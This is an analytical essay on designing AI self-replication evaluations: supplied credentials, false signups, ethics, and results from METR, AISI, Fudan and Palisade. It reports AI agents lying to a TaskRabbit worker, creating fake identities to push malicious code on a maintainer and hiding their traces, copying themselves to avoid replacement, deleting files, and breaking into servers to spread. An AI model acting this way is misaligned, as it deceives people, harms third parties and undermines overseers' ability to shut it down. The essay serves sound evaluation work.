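No practical test could exclude human help altogether. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra describes "self-sufficient AI" as systems that control enough factories, mines and robots to keep growing their own population without any physical or mental work from people. An agent that rents a machine from AWS fails this standard because people build and run the data centre. At the opposite extreme, a person could open every account, log in to every machine and leave the agent only an installation script to run.

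METR's idea of a bottleneck helps with the cases in between. One way to apply it is to ask what limits the number of copies. If a helper has to open another account for each new copy, growth depends on the helper's time and willingness, so a human is the bottleneck. If the helper supplies one account and then leaves, growth depends on what the agent can do with that account and, before long, on whether the agent can pay.

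Suppose a helper makes a one-off gift of B dollars to a group of N running copies, each of which costs c dollars an hour and earns e dollars an hour. As long as the copies cost more than they earn, the money lasts for B / (N(c − e)) hours. At $1 an hour, $1,000 would keep one copy that earned nothing running for about six weeks, or ten copies for about four days. If each copy earned 50 cents an hour, these times would double, but making more copies would still use up the money sooner. Once each copy earns more than it costs, the group can keep growing without outside money.

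To find out whether an agent with a funded account can support itself, testers would have to run it until the supplied money ran out, or separately measure how much it could earn.

If all of an agent's copies run under one supplied account, the provider can stop them all by closing it. An agent that fills that account with copies has shown that it can install and start them, but not that it would be hard to shut down. To show that, it would need to spread to places its helper didn't supply.

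A sensible limit would be to give the agent its first account and require it to get the second itself. ARC originally asked roughly this about GPT-4, namely whether the system could get more resources if it was given some to start with. An agent that hired or persuaded somebody to open its second account would still pass, because METR counts human help that a system obtains for itself. If the tester supplied the second account, the tester would not learn whether the agent could have obtained that help.

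A well-organised criminal group could open hundreds of accounts, and testers might reasonably want to study that case. But the result would depend heavily on the group's resources. METR also lists as an open question which actors would have the expertise and motivation to steal a highly advanced agent and set it up. Testers should at least fix the helper's budget, number of accounts and hours of work before the run. Without these limits, the possibility of a malicious helper could justify any amount of help, up to doing the whole task.

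How much help it is realistic to assume also depends on what the developer is deciding. METR's protocol distinguishes between possessing a model's weights, using the model internally, deploying it and building an improved version. If a developer is considering publishing the weights, it is realistic to assume generous help, because anyone could download the model, fine-tune it and pay its bills. If the decision is about internal use, agents are more likely to get access through the developer's own keys, some of which they may already hold.

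Tests that assume an agent will get more help than it really would lead to false alarms. METR accepts some false alarms because it intends its protocol only as a conservative early warning. When a model crosses a threshold, METR thinks the right response will often be to pause and develop better tests, rather than take expensive precautions against a risk that may not exist. But it also worries that developers under pressure could design the new tests to produce the result they want. Credentials would make this easy, because if a model crossed the threshold with a supplied account, its developer could repeat the test without one, see the agent fail at the signup page and declare the model safe. Developers can guard against suspicion of this by announcing before the first run whether they will also test without the account, and how they will respond to each result.

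## Ethical and legal limits on real signups

If a developer doesn't supply an account for the test, the agent has to open one itself. Real signup forms require customers to identify themselves, and an agent without a sponsor has no legal name, billing address or bank account. It can finish the form only by inventing a customer or posing as an existing one.

An agent can sign up honestly by entering the testing organisation's name, address and card. But it then relies on the testers' identity, as it would with a supplied account, so the run mainly tests whether it can fill in forms and retrieve verification codes. A dishonest signup would reveal more about what an agent could do without a sponsor, but it is much harder to justify.

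### What providers' terms allow

The AWS service terms, updated in May (AWS, 2026), require customers to give details that are "accurate, complete, and not misleading" when they register. The same clause covers requests for higher usage limits, so an agent that gave a false reason for wanting more graphics processors would also break it. The clause concerns whether the details are true, regardless of who enters them, so an agent that entered its testers' real details would comply.

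Somebody must still accept the contract. Customers accept the AWS customer agreement (AWS, 2026) by clicking a button, which confirms that they can lawfully make contracts and, if they are acting for an organisation, that they have authority to bind it. An agent can click the button, but it can't truthfully confirm that it is a customer in its own right. An employee with authority to bind the organisation could take over for that step.

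GitHub, a platform where programmers share code, has stricter rules. It requires a human to create every account and bans registration by bots or other automated methods. It does allow "machine accounts" for automated tasks, as long as a person sets up the account, accepts the terms, gives a valid email address and takes responsibility for its actions. A tester may therefore set up an account for an agent, but even an honest agent may not do the signup itself.

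Email providers' rules matter most because nearly every other signup requires an email address. Google (2026) forbids creating fake accounts, bypassing its protective measures and "hiding or misrepresenting who you are in order to violate these terms". An older version of Google's *Gmail Program Policies* also banned creating accounts "by automated means". The version Google (2025) published last November has no such sentence, so an honest automated signup may now be easier to defend. It is still risky, since an agent that solves a CAPTCHA is arguably bypassing a protective measure. Microsoft's consumer terms, which cover Outlook, forbid "creating fake accounts" and "automating inauthentic activity". Microsoft's (2026) summary of its September changes lists no change to these rules.

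A provider that discovers a false signup can close the account. AWS can suspend a customer immediately if it reasonably determines that their use could be fraudulent, and can still charge them for what they have used. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says breach of contract is perhaps the most immediate legal risk when an agent violates a platform's terms.

Whether a false signup is a crime depends on the country and the facts. Fraud generally requires dishonesty and intent to gain something or cause a loss, so a tester who invents a customer but pays the bill is less likely to have committed it than one who leaves the provider unpaid. Using a real person's name or identity document without permission is more serious, because it can leave that person with debts or a damaged record. An agent cannot be prosecuted or sued, so any liability would fall on the people who gave it the goal and started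 the run.

Supplying an account doesn't solve every legal problem, because the provider's rules also cover what the agent does with it. Google Cloud, for example, forbids customers to use its services for fraud or phishing, or to let anyone else do so. In the 2023 pilot's phishing task, the agent had to put a fake login page on a real company's servers. The targeted student had agreed to this, but rules like Google Cloud's would have forbidden the page even if the testers had opened the account themselves.

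### People who never agreed to take part

In ARC's 2023 tests of GPT-4, some of the phishing targets were volunteers, such as a friend who shared an email address and agreed that the model could try to steal their login details. In other tests, ARC employees played the victims. But the TaskRabbit worker who solved a CAPTCHA for GPT-4 did not know that the customer was a language model or that the job was part of an experiment.

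Research ethics boards review studies like these. Under US federal rules for research on people, a board can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the study would be impractical without the waiver, and the waiver does not harm participants' rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must also explain the study to participants afterwards. A private organisation without federal funding may not need a board's approval, but the rules are still a useful standard.

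An ethics board would have few objections to employees playing roles, as long as they were free to decline. The scientific drawback is that an employee who knows the email is fake can only guess whether it would have fooled them.

A board would probably also accept the volunteer, with some conditions. Friends of the researchers may find it awkward to refuse, and a real mailbox contains messages from people who have not consented to anything. An email account created for the experiment, with nothing private in it, would solve the second problem.

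The TaskRabbit exchange is much harder to approve. The job was small, the risk was low, and the ARC researcher supervising the exchange would have taken over if the model had written anything likely to upset or frustrate the worker. But the worker had asked directly whether the customer was a robot, presumably because the answer mattered, and the model lied. Because the exchange was supervised, the researcher who pasted in the model's reply knowingly passed on the lie.

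A board would probably have rejected the exchange in this form, because ARC had a practicable alternative. It could have recruited workers who agreed beforehand to join a study that might mislead them, and explained the deception afterwards, as psychologists often do. Workers who expect to be misled may be more suspicious than ordinary ones, so the model might have succeeded less often, but ARC would still have learned whether GPT-4 could think of a plausible excuse. A board might instead have decided that the worker was not a research subject, since ARC was studying the model. That decision would have settled the procedural question, but it would not have made the lie any more acceptable to the worker.

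Real signups would involve more people like this worker, most of whom the testers would never meet. A provider's staff might have to investigate a suspicious account, answer the agent's complaints when a form rejected it, or deal with an unpaid bill. Handling one attempt would take them a few minutes. But evaluators need many attempts to measure a success rate, and OpenAI ran its replication tasks for GPT-4o across 100 trials. A hundred false signups for every new model would be a considerable nuisance, and a provider's fraud team couldn't distinguish them from an attack.

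### What agents did with live internet access

Supervision like ARC's is only practical when an agent acts slowly enough for a person to check each step. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which agents worked by themselves with access to the open internet. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test that required them to solve a challenge on a simulated network, such as finding a protected piece of data. AISI ran seven models for a total of 122 runs to compare an existing network with a new one. It deliberately allowed internet access, partly so that the agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that normally block dangerous requests.

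In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorised, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their 44 combined runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent.

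One AI agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept, then created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but it judged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

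GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions had broken its terms. It also suspended the account the agent had created, according to Lowenstein Sandler. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted.

One of the agents created false identities because they were useful for its task, although this was not a replication evaluation and nobody had asked the agents to open accounts. An agent whose task is to open an account would have a more direct reason to create a false identity.

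The difficulty of the task may also have contributed. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended limits. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards more transgressive solutions. An agent without a phone or a bank card has almost no honest way to complete a signup that requires both, so testers who set this task on the live internet could create the same pressure.

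Supplying the account would remove that pressure but wouldn't guarantee good behaviour. In some of AISI's runs, the agents acted this way even though they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI also had not told them to avoid deceiving people or to stay off the open internet, because it had not been clear that earlier models needed such instructions.

Live internet access can also spoil the measurement. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing the accounts it had left behind. Later agents found and used these accounts. In a replication evaluation, an agent that found such an account would have a credential the testers did not know about. If it then rented a machine and started a copy, the testers could easily record an end-to-end success even though the agent had skipped the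 signup.

Supporters of live testing can fairly argue that a closed test might never have revealed this behaviour, which AISI calls "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover". But the evaluation was not designed to look for it. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and staff then stopped the runs within an hour. The discovery was valuable, but the maintainer had not agreed to be involved. AISI is now adding monitoring that can block actions during a run, and will require testers to justify internet access each time.

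AISI cannot yet say when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, or to what extent they thought they were in a fictional scenario. This matters for judging the model's intentions, but the maintainer had to deal with the fake identities either way.

### Supplied keys can cause harm too

Giving an agent a working key avoids a false signup, but the key can be stolen. METR (2026) reported such a theft in a security update published in August. A researcher was running agents on a rented machine that held a key for METR's account with a model developer. A flaw in the researcher's app left the machine open to the public internet for several days in March. An attacker got the key and used it for three weeks to run publicly available models, consuming about $600,000 worth of credits that the developer had given METR for free.

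The reasons METR gives for not noticing the theft sooner would apply to many evaluators. Its staff were used to experiments that consumed a lot of computing power and produced odd error messages. Nobody was paying for the credits, so spending had no natural ceiling, and at the time METR could not limit spending on keys of this kind. The stolen key was not part of a replication test, but ARC's 2023 scenario for GPT-4 included a similar credential, an account with a language-model API. An agent that misused such a key might be just as hard to notice, because its activity would look like an evaluation.

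Testers are also attractive targets because of the access they hold. In May, attackers who seemed to want money, and perhaps access to advanced models, began probing METR's public systems. Around the same time, METR had accidentally made unpublished evaluation data readable through its public transcript viewer, though it found no sign that the attackers used this. An agent's transcript can include any password or key that appears during a run, so testers should remove these before storing or publishing it.

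Testers are responsible if an agent or a thief misuses an account they supply. The AWS customer agreement, for example, holds customers responsible for everything that happens under their accounts, even if they did not authorise it. This is a good reason for caution, but also a reason to supply credentials. When a key leaks, much of the harm falls on the testers, who chose to run the test and can cancel the key, whereas a false signup harms a provider and its staff from the start. This advantage shrinks if somebody uses the key to attack others, so testers should limit what the key can do.

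### Safer ways to test

Besides a false signup or an unrestricted account, testers have several options, each of which makes the test less realistic in a different way.

| Arrangement | What testers can learn | What it loses in realism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest signup in the tester's name, where the terms allow it | Whether the agent can complete forms and retrieve codes | The tester's identity and card get the agent past the hardest checks |
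| False signup with the provider's consent | Whether that provider's checks stop the agent | The agent cannot look for a provider with weaker checks |
| Mock signup site on a closed network | How the agent handles each check, including whether it lies | The site has only the checks that its designers included |
| Capped and revocable account | Whether the agent can do the later steps | The agent skips the signup and cannot grow beyond the cap |

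Some providers now welcome agents, as Cloudflare does under its arrangement with Stripe. Cloudflare has also introduced temporary accounts for agents that would otherwise get stuck at signup or login. Testers can use these services without deceiving anyone. But Cloudflare designed them to make access easier for agents, so an agent's success with them is weak evidence of how it would do on a signup page meant to keep bots out.

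In a harder test, a provider could let an agent attempt false signups on its ordinary page. The provider would leave its fraud checks on and not warn its investigators, but one manager would know about the test and could stop it at any time. Companies often test their own security in a similar way. As a limited precedent, Google's terms exempt its own safety and bug testing programmes from the ban on tricking its AI systems into breaking their rules, but make no such exception for fake accounts.

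This would be the most realistic of the four arrangements, but the result would apply to only one provider. Companies that are confident in their checks are probably more willing to volunteer, whereas an agent trying to replicate would look for the weakest checks. In the 2023 pilot, the phishing agent moved on to a second hosting company after a security check deterred it at the first. Consent also covers only the company that gives it, so if the agent needed a phone number or a bank card in a false name, the testers would need permission from the phone company and the bank too.

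A mock site avoids these problems because nobody outside the test is involved. Testers can repeat the signup hundreds of times, change one check at a time and see where the agent fails. They can also let the agent give false information, since the only customer records are fictional. The network must be closed, or an agent that gets stuck on the mock site could try a real one.

A mock site is only as hard to get past as its designers make it. A real provider can compare a new customer with millions of others, look up the history of an internet address and ask the bank about the card. Those records are much harder to imitate than the questions on a signup form. The agent may also realise that the site is fake and behave differently. A high score on a mock site is therefore weak evidence that the agent could get past a real provider's checks. A low score is more informative if the mock checks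 are clearly easier than real ones and the testers have confirmed that the site works.

Capped accounts suit tests of the later steps. Since its key was stolen, METR has shortened the life of its credentials, reduced their permissions and added spending alerts where possible. Replication testers could do the same and set a firm spending limit as well. With a cap like Stripe's default of $100 a month, the thief who took METR's key could have spent at most $200, even if the three weeks had spanned two months.

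A cap this low could also end a replication test early. At $1 an hour for a machine, $100 would keep one copy running for about four days, so the testers would learn whether the agent could start a copy but not whether it could keep many running. They could still learn something about persistence by cancelling the key partway through and seeing whether the agent had prepared another way to keep its copies running. They should do this only on a closed network, because on the open internet an agent that had just lost its account would have a strong reason to open a real one under a false name.

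## The case that supplied credentials overstate readiness

A capped account lets testers study the later steps safely, but a high score can make an agent look closer to replicating on its own than it is. Critics can give three reasons. Supplying the account removes part of what the test is meant to measure, the account is better than one the agent could have got for itself, and readers tend to forget that anyone supplied it. Testers can reply to all three that a result with supplied access is good evidence if they describe it correctly, so any exaggeration comes from the reporting rather than the design.

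### What a funded account removes

An agent given a funded cloud account doesn't have to make money or get computing power, which are two components of ARA. Even a perfect score on the remaining steps can't show that the agent could do either without a sponsor.

Leaving parts of replication untested mattered less in 2023 than it does now. The agents that Kinniment and colleagues tested failed most of their tasks even when given accounts, so the untested parts hardly affected the conclusion. Passing would not have shown that the agents could replicate, because an agent might complete every task and still be unable to earn money. As agents start to pass, more of the remaining doubt is about the parts that weren't tested.

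The best-known example is a March 2025 preprint, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, by Xudong Pan and colleagues at Fudan University. They gave agents built on 32 language models ten attempts each to copy themselves, and 11 of the agents succeeded at least once. The preprint's discussion gives the number as nine, perhaps a figure left over from an earlier draft. The two best agents each succeeded in seven of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate between about 35% and 93%. Pan and colleagues defined self-replication as creating a running, separate copy "on a target device which it has access to", so their definition assumed access.

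They nevertheless called the first milestone of their test "resource acquisition". The agent ran in a container, an isolated environment that behaves much like a small virtual machine, and had to ask an authorisation server for a second container to copy itself into. For ethical reasons, the researchers built this server on their own network, modelling it on Google's cloud service. A program that wants a machine from Google's cloud goes through three stages:

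1. Somebody registers the program and receives an ID and a secret.
2. The program exchanges these for a temporary token.
3. The program uses the token to start a machine.

The researchers did the registration themselves and put the ID, secret and server address in the agent's instructions. The agent only had to send two requests, one for the token and one for the container. This showed that it could use credentials, but not that it could pass the identity and payment checks a real provider requires before issuing them.

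Pan and colleagues are just as generous in labeling earlier work. Their table comparing their test with others lists METR's GPT-J task as making the agent pass authentication, although METR's testers had already configured the agent's AWS keys.

The agent still had to move its own weights and code into the new container, notice that the researchers had left some necessary packages off the software list, and start both the model and the program around it. To help with this, its files included a script for starting the model. An attempt counted as a success if the copy was running and replied to a greeting, so the test did not measure whether the copy could keep itself running.

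Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they supplied the computing resources and defend the choice in two ways. First, they argue that users already give agents access to other devices, for example to help manage servers, and that an agent may find passwords in files it reads. This is a good defence of a claim about agents inside a company's network. Second, they describe resource acquisition and self-replication as "two orthogonal capability axes", meaning an agent can be good at one and bad at the other.

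That is probably right, but it is a reason to measure both skills, because an agent without a sponsor has to get a machine as well as copy itself. Suppose an agent can copy itself in 70% of attempts when it has a machine, but can get a machine in only 5% of attempts. If success at one step doesn't affect the other, it will complete both in 3.5% of attempts. A score of 70% with a machine supplied is compatible with any end-to-end score from zero to 70%.

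The size of the exaggeration depends on where agents fail. In the break-in experiments of Air and colleagues, the agents had to win access themselves, so it is possible to see how much difference supplying it would have made. Claude Opus 4.5's runs went as follows:

| Stage reached | Number of runs |
| --- | --- |
| Started | 43 |
| Gained full control of the target server | 37 |
| Found the model files | 37 |
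| Obtained the weights | 32 |
| Started a model server | 26 |
| Got a reply from the model | 6 |

The agent failed in six runs before gaining access, apparently all because of refusals, and in 31 runs afterwards. Giving it access to the server would have raised its success rate only from 14% (6 of 43) to 16% (6 of 37). GPT-5 did worse. It found the model files in 42 runs but never got a reply from a copy. Supplying access would not have hidden the main obstacle for these agents.

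This is evidence that access isn't the only hard part, but it doesn't show that access is easy. The researchers had made the servers simple to break into, and on better-defended ones the same agents would have failed at the start of many more runs. Agents are also getting better at the later steps. GPT-5.4 got a reply from all 12 of the model servers it started. If this continues, success rates in tests with supplied access will approach 100%, and the tests will stop distinguishing between agents. Nearly all the uncertainty will then be about the steps that the testers removed.

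Some supplied access makes copying almost trivial. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, agents could manage a Kubernetes cluster, a group of machines with software that runs programs across them. An agent could add a copy of its service with a single command, and nine of the 13 model configurations in the main load-balancing results did so in all ten trials. The setup suited a study of propensity, but those perfect scores would be very weak evidence of skill.

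Accurate reporting answers only part of the missing-component argument. Few critics would dispute that "can copy itself onto a machine it already has permission to use" is a fair description of the Fudan result. But that description provides no evidence about whether the agent could earn money or open an account, so testers who want to make a claim about ARA still have to test those abilities.

### Access that an agent could not win

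An account opened by testers usually has a valid card and a real organisation behind it, and it may have higher quotas. An agent that opened an account with invented details would start with a new customer's limits, could fail a fraud review, and might lose the account after a complaint. An agent that does well with the testers' account may therefore do much worse with its own.

Whether an agent can keep replicating depends heavily on how long its accounts stay open. Suppose a provider closes each account after L hours on average and that, until then, the copy using it starts r working copies an hour on new accounts. Each copy then leaves R = rL successors on average. The group grows if R is above 1 and eventually dies out if R is below 1. At one new copy every 50 hours, R is 0.48 if accounts last 24 hours and 2 if they last 100 hours. A test on an account that nobody is going to close may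 show how quickly the agent can install copies, but it can't show whether the group would grow or die out.

None of these studies compares the same agent on a supplied account and on one it opened itself, so there is little direct evidence on how much the quality of access matters. The closest evidence comes from extra trials in which Pan and colleagues made the target container harder to use by removing essential software, having other programs occupy the network ports the agent needed, or leaving too little disk space for the model. An agent built on Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct still copied itself under these conditions, though Pan and colleagues do not report how often.

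To free ports and disk space, the agent shut down other running programs and deleted files that were already on the target. In a container built for the experiment, nobody objected. On a company's server, one of the places where Pan and colleagues expect agents to have access, somebody would probably have noticed the missing files and removed the agent. Supplied access can therefore hide the consequences of clumsy methods as well as make the work easier.

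The rules attached to an agent's access can also change its score. In further trials for *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, the instructions forbade agents to consume cluster resources. OpenAI's o4-mini went from copying itself in 90% of trials to 20%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 100% to zero. Claude Sonnet 4 still copied itself every time. These differences reflect obedience more than ability. A spending limit enforced by the provider would have stopped all three agents.

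Security experts have made similar criticisms of tests in which agents gain access by themselves. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compares many test environments to "soft jelly". He expects the agents studied by Air and colleagues to look much less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. He adds that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every copy would be very conspicuous. A supplied cloud account is fairly realistic in this respect, though, because cloud customers ordinarily rent machines and download large models.

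Anthropic's October 2026 experiments on small models spreading between poorly secured household devices raise the same problem, even though this route needs no cloud account. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, the open model GLM-5.2 and stronger ones completed the whole process, but in simplified tests from which Anthropic had removed some security steps. Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* adds that the network was emulated and that breaking into the devices was trivial. Withholding credentials therefore doesn't make a test realistic if the testers weaken the defences instead.

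Supplied access is also not always better than what an agent could get for itself. Testers usually provide one account with a spending cap, which they can close at any time. An agent that had opened 20 accounts with different companies would lose little if one of them closed. An agent able to pass a provider's checks may also be better than average at installing software, so its success rate once it has access could be higher than a test with supplied access suggests. Supplied credentials probably overstate readiness in most cases, but nobody has measured the bias.

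Better reporting does the least to address this argument. A tester can truthfully write that an agent succeeded "given a funded account in good standing", but the reader still won't know how it would manage with a new account under suspicion. To find out, testers have to make the access worse. They could start the agent with a new customer's quotas, freeze the account for a day as if for a fraud review, or close it without warning. None of this requires a false signup, so testers can supply credentials and still address much of the problem.

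### What readers remember

The Fudan group's first paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), covered only two models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, which copied themselves in 50% and 90% of ten trials. The phrase "red line" spread much more widely than the conditions of the test. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* put the phrase in its headline but explained only in the text that the models had been following orders. Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself* opened by reporting that AI had crossed a critical red line and replicated itself. The project's website, *Breaking the Wall of AI Self-Replication*, then quoted this statement from Live Science among its testimonials, presenting a claim from the paper's own title as if it were independent support.

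Whether the agents had crossed a red line depends on whose line it was. In their 2025 preprint, Pan and colleagues quote several versions, including a consensus statement by Yoshua Bengio and other scientists, the ministerial statement from the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, and the "critical" risk level in OpenAI's safety framework of the time. The main tests in that preprint compare with them as follows:

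| Version of the line | Did the agents cross it? |
| --- | --- |
| Fudan group: creating a running, separate copy on a device the system can access | Yes, 11 of 32 did |
| Bengio and others: being able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance | Debatable, because the researchers gave the order and supplied the machine |
| Seoul ministers: replicating and adapting without explicit human approval or permission | No, because the agents were carrying out an instruction |
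| OpenAI: surviving profitably and replicating in the wild with minimal instruction | No, because the agents earned nothing and never left the researchers' network |

The preprint describes one run that comes closer to the Seoul version. An agent read that its operators were about to replace it and copied itself to another machine, although nobody had mentioned replication. But it had instructions to keep the system running and preserve its processes during the upgrade. Pan and colleagues report this as a single case, without a success rate.

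The Fudan tests also provide little evidence that the copies would be hard to shut down. The original and its copy ran in containers on the same physical server, so unplugging that server would have stopped both. Pan and colleagues recognise that copies can be separate in their processes, software or hardware, but they did not require separate hardware.

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* argues more broadly that even an accurate success rate is a poor guide to danger. In its load-balancing test, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Claude Sonnet 4 both copied themselves in all ten trials. Qwen made more copies than it needed every time, 66 in total, while Claude made exactly two per trial, never more than required. A reader who saw only the two 100% success rates would think the agents equally risky.

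AISI's trends report, released in December 2025, contains a milder example. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) describes the report as "designed to cut through hype and misinformation". In the executive summary, AISI writes that its self-replication scores rose from 5% to 60% and that it had no evidence of spontaneous attempts. But it does not state until the fifth section that these figures cover only 11 of its 20 tasks, and that it thought real-world success unlikely.

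The missing-component argument doesn't apply to AISI in the same way, because its tasks include identity checks and buying computing power. But the 60% figure is an average over separate tasks, and a reader may mistake it for the chance of a complete replication. AISI notes that a real agent would have to complete several actions in sequence without being detected. If replication had four stages, an agent with one attempt and a 60% chance at each would complete all four about 13% of the time. Retries would raise that figure, and the obstacles that AISI simplified away would lower it.

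AISI also says its scores might be too low because it often could not fine-tune the models, gave them less computing power during the tests than they could have used, and did not always build custom scaffolding. The 60% score may therefore understate what the models could have done on these tasks, even if it overstates what they could do outside them. AISI's judgement that real-world success was unlikely covered only models released up to October 2025, so applying it to current models could give false reassurance.

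The reply that the reporting is at fault is persuasive here. The Fudan experiments would have attracted little criticism if their title had mentioned access, and AISI could have included its caveats in the summary by adding one sentence. Journalists can also report the test conditions when they know them, as The Straits Times did in its account of Anthropic's simplified tests.

But disclosure alone is not enough. Pan and colleagues published more detail than most evaluators do, including the full instruction to the agent and the secret it contained, yet they claimed in the same preprint that current systems had passed the red line. They left the supplied access out of the abstract. Most people who hear about a result never read the methods, so the condition has to appear beside the number. The design was also partly at fault, because the researchers named a milestone "resource acquisition"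 and so gave every agent that used the supplied key credit for acquiring resources.

Withholding credentials would not stop people from reporting results without the test conditions. If every agent failed at the signup page, a news outlet could run the headline "AI cannot copy itself," which would be as misleading as the stories about the red line.

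## Whether identity and payment checks are the real bottleneck

Much of the disagreement about supplying accounts is about how much identity and payment checks hinder an agent. If these checks are the main obstacle to replication, a test that supplies accounts removes most of the difficulty. Supplying an account changes the result very little if an agent could pass the checks easily or get computing power without facing them.

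The checks are the bottleneck only if agents usually fail them and the routes around them are closed or much worse. A low success rate at one signup page doesn't establish even the first condition. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of getting through any one provider's signup. If its failures at different providers are independent, it has a 64% chance of getting through at least one of 50. But if it fails because it has no valid card, it will fail at all 50. Testers therefore need to know why an agent failed as well as how often.

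### Renting a machine without a sponsor

A TechCrunch article, summarised by the Albanian news site Albeu, reported the view that payment and identity are serious obstacles. Outside a laboratory, agents would need servers that stay available and a lot of computing power, and researchers think that getting and paying for these without human help is an important obstacle. In AISI's tests, models completed some of the separate tasks but had trouble with identity verification and with keeping copies running for long periods.

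AISI's finding is the most direct evidence for this view, because its tests include the checks. But agents also had trouble keeping copies running, and giving them an account would not fully solve that. AISI's 2025 scores were lower for copying and persistence than for getting money and computing power, which also suggests that the checks are one of several obstacles, though it is unclear how hard AISI made the checks.

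Hardware is a separate obstacle. Geo News (2026) reports that sceptics argue AI models are too large to move around efficiently and that a rogue model would struggle to get enough computing power to run independently. How serious an obstacle this is depends on the model. Air and colleagues ran Qwen3.6-27B on one data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on two. GLM-5.2, a much bigger model that anyone can download, takes up over a terabyte, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. It would need at least 13 of these 80-gigabyte processors just to hold its weights.

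The table gives the rent for one copy at an illustrative price of $1 an hour for each processor.

| Model | Processors | Rent for 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 1 | $720 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 2 | $1,440 |
| GLM-5.2 | At least 13 | At least $9,360 |

Renting at $3 an hour would triple these costs. Compressing the weights would lower them, usually with some loss of ability. But an agent might not need an expensive model. In Air and colleagues' break-in experiments, the 27-billion-parameter model produced a working copy in 33% of the runs in which it did not refuse, compared with 19% for the larger Qwen model. A person could earn $720 a month from part-time freelance work, so the rent alone doesn't rule out a self-supporting agent.

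A rogue agent may find it harder to make a profit than to earn its first month's server rent. Companies pay to run these models, so the work must often be worth more than the hosting. But anyone can host a downloadable model and sell access to it, and competition tends to push the price of its output towards the cost of producing it. A rogue agent selling ordinary work would face the same competition, with no references and no way to sue a client who refused to pay. It might earn more through crime or by running a stolen model that no lawful company could sell.

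Identity checks matter too, because an agent might do $50 of work in a day and be unable to collect the payment. Testers could estimate how much of the problem this explains by comparing an agent's income with and without a supplied account for receiving payments. If the agent still earned less than its rent with the account, its earning ability would be the main obstacle.

### METR's threat model and the developers' thresholds

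METR introduced its rogue replication threat model in 2024, according to Air and colleagues, and it covers agents that steal computing power as well as those that rent it. On this view, a failed signup is reassuring only if the agent's other routes to computing power are also closed.

AI developers have given replication a smaller role in their safety policies. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic originally listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would trigger its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. In 2024, Anthropic downgraded replication to a checkpoint that did not by itself require those safeguards, and in 2026 it removed replication from the ASL-3 capability thresholds. OpenAI moved replication from a tracked category to a research category, so replication no longer determines whether OpenAI can release a model.

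A reasonable argument for this lower priority is that an extra copy does little harm just by existing, and developers can test separately for the abilities that would make it dangerous, such as hacking or training a more capable successor. The opposing argument, which Kinniment and colleagues gave for an early threshold, is that it is very hard to limit what a self-supporting agent might go on to do.

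If payment checks are what currently stops agents, the second argument becomes stronger. A developer without a replication threshold would then be relying on cloud providers and banks to contain its models with checks designed to catch human fraudsters.

### Breaking in instead of signing up

In a study by Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, a safety group, AI agents got their servers by breaking into them. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working copy of a model in 29 of the 36 runs in which it did not refuse (81%). Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, did so in 2 of 36 (6%). The samples are small, but the plausible ranges are far apart, at about 65% to 90% for the newer model and 2% to 18% for the older one, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

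The researchers had these agents install Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead of copying themselves, because an agent built on Claude sends requests to Anthropic's servers and has no access to its own weights. They wanted to estimate how well downloadable models might do once those models catch up with the best proprietary ones. The 81% is therefore evidence about skill at breaking into weak servers and installing a model there, not about whether Claude could get its own weights out of Anthropic.

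In one demonstration, researchers gave a single prompt to an agent built on Qwen3.6-27B, running on a machine in Canada. The agent broke into a server in the United States and started a copy of itself there. That copy did the same on a server in Finland, and the next copy did the same on one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes without human intervention.

A single chain doesn't show how often this would work. In the larger set of trials with Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, success fell from 19% at the first target to 9% at the second and 6% at the third, which had different flaws. At rates of 6% to 9%, a copy would need about 11 to 17 attempts on similar targets to leave one successor on average. On the open internet, an agent could easily make that many attempts if it could find enough similar targets and nobody stopped it.

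Experts disagree about how many such targets exist. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, warns in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* that we are rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI. Jamieson O'Reilly compared the test environments to soft jelly but grants that the research has value. His criticism is persuasive for companies with even moderate monitoring. But real companies have weaknesses too. In July 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, OpenAI's agents used exposed credentials and security flaws to run code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

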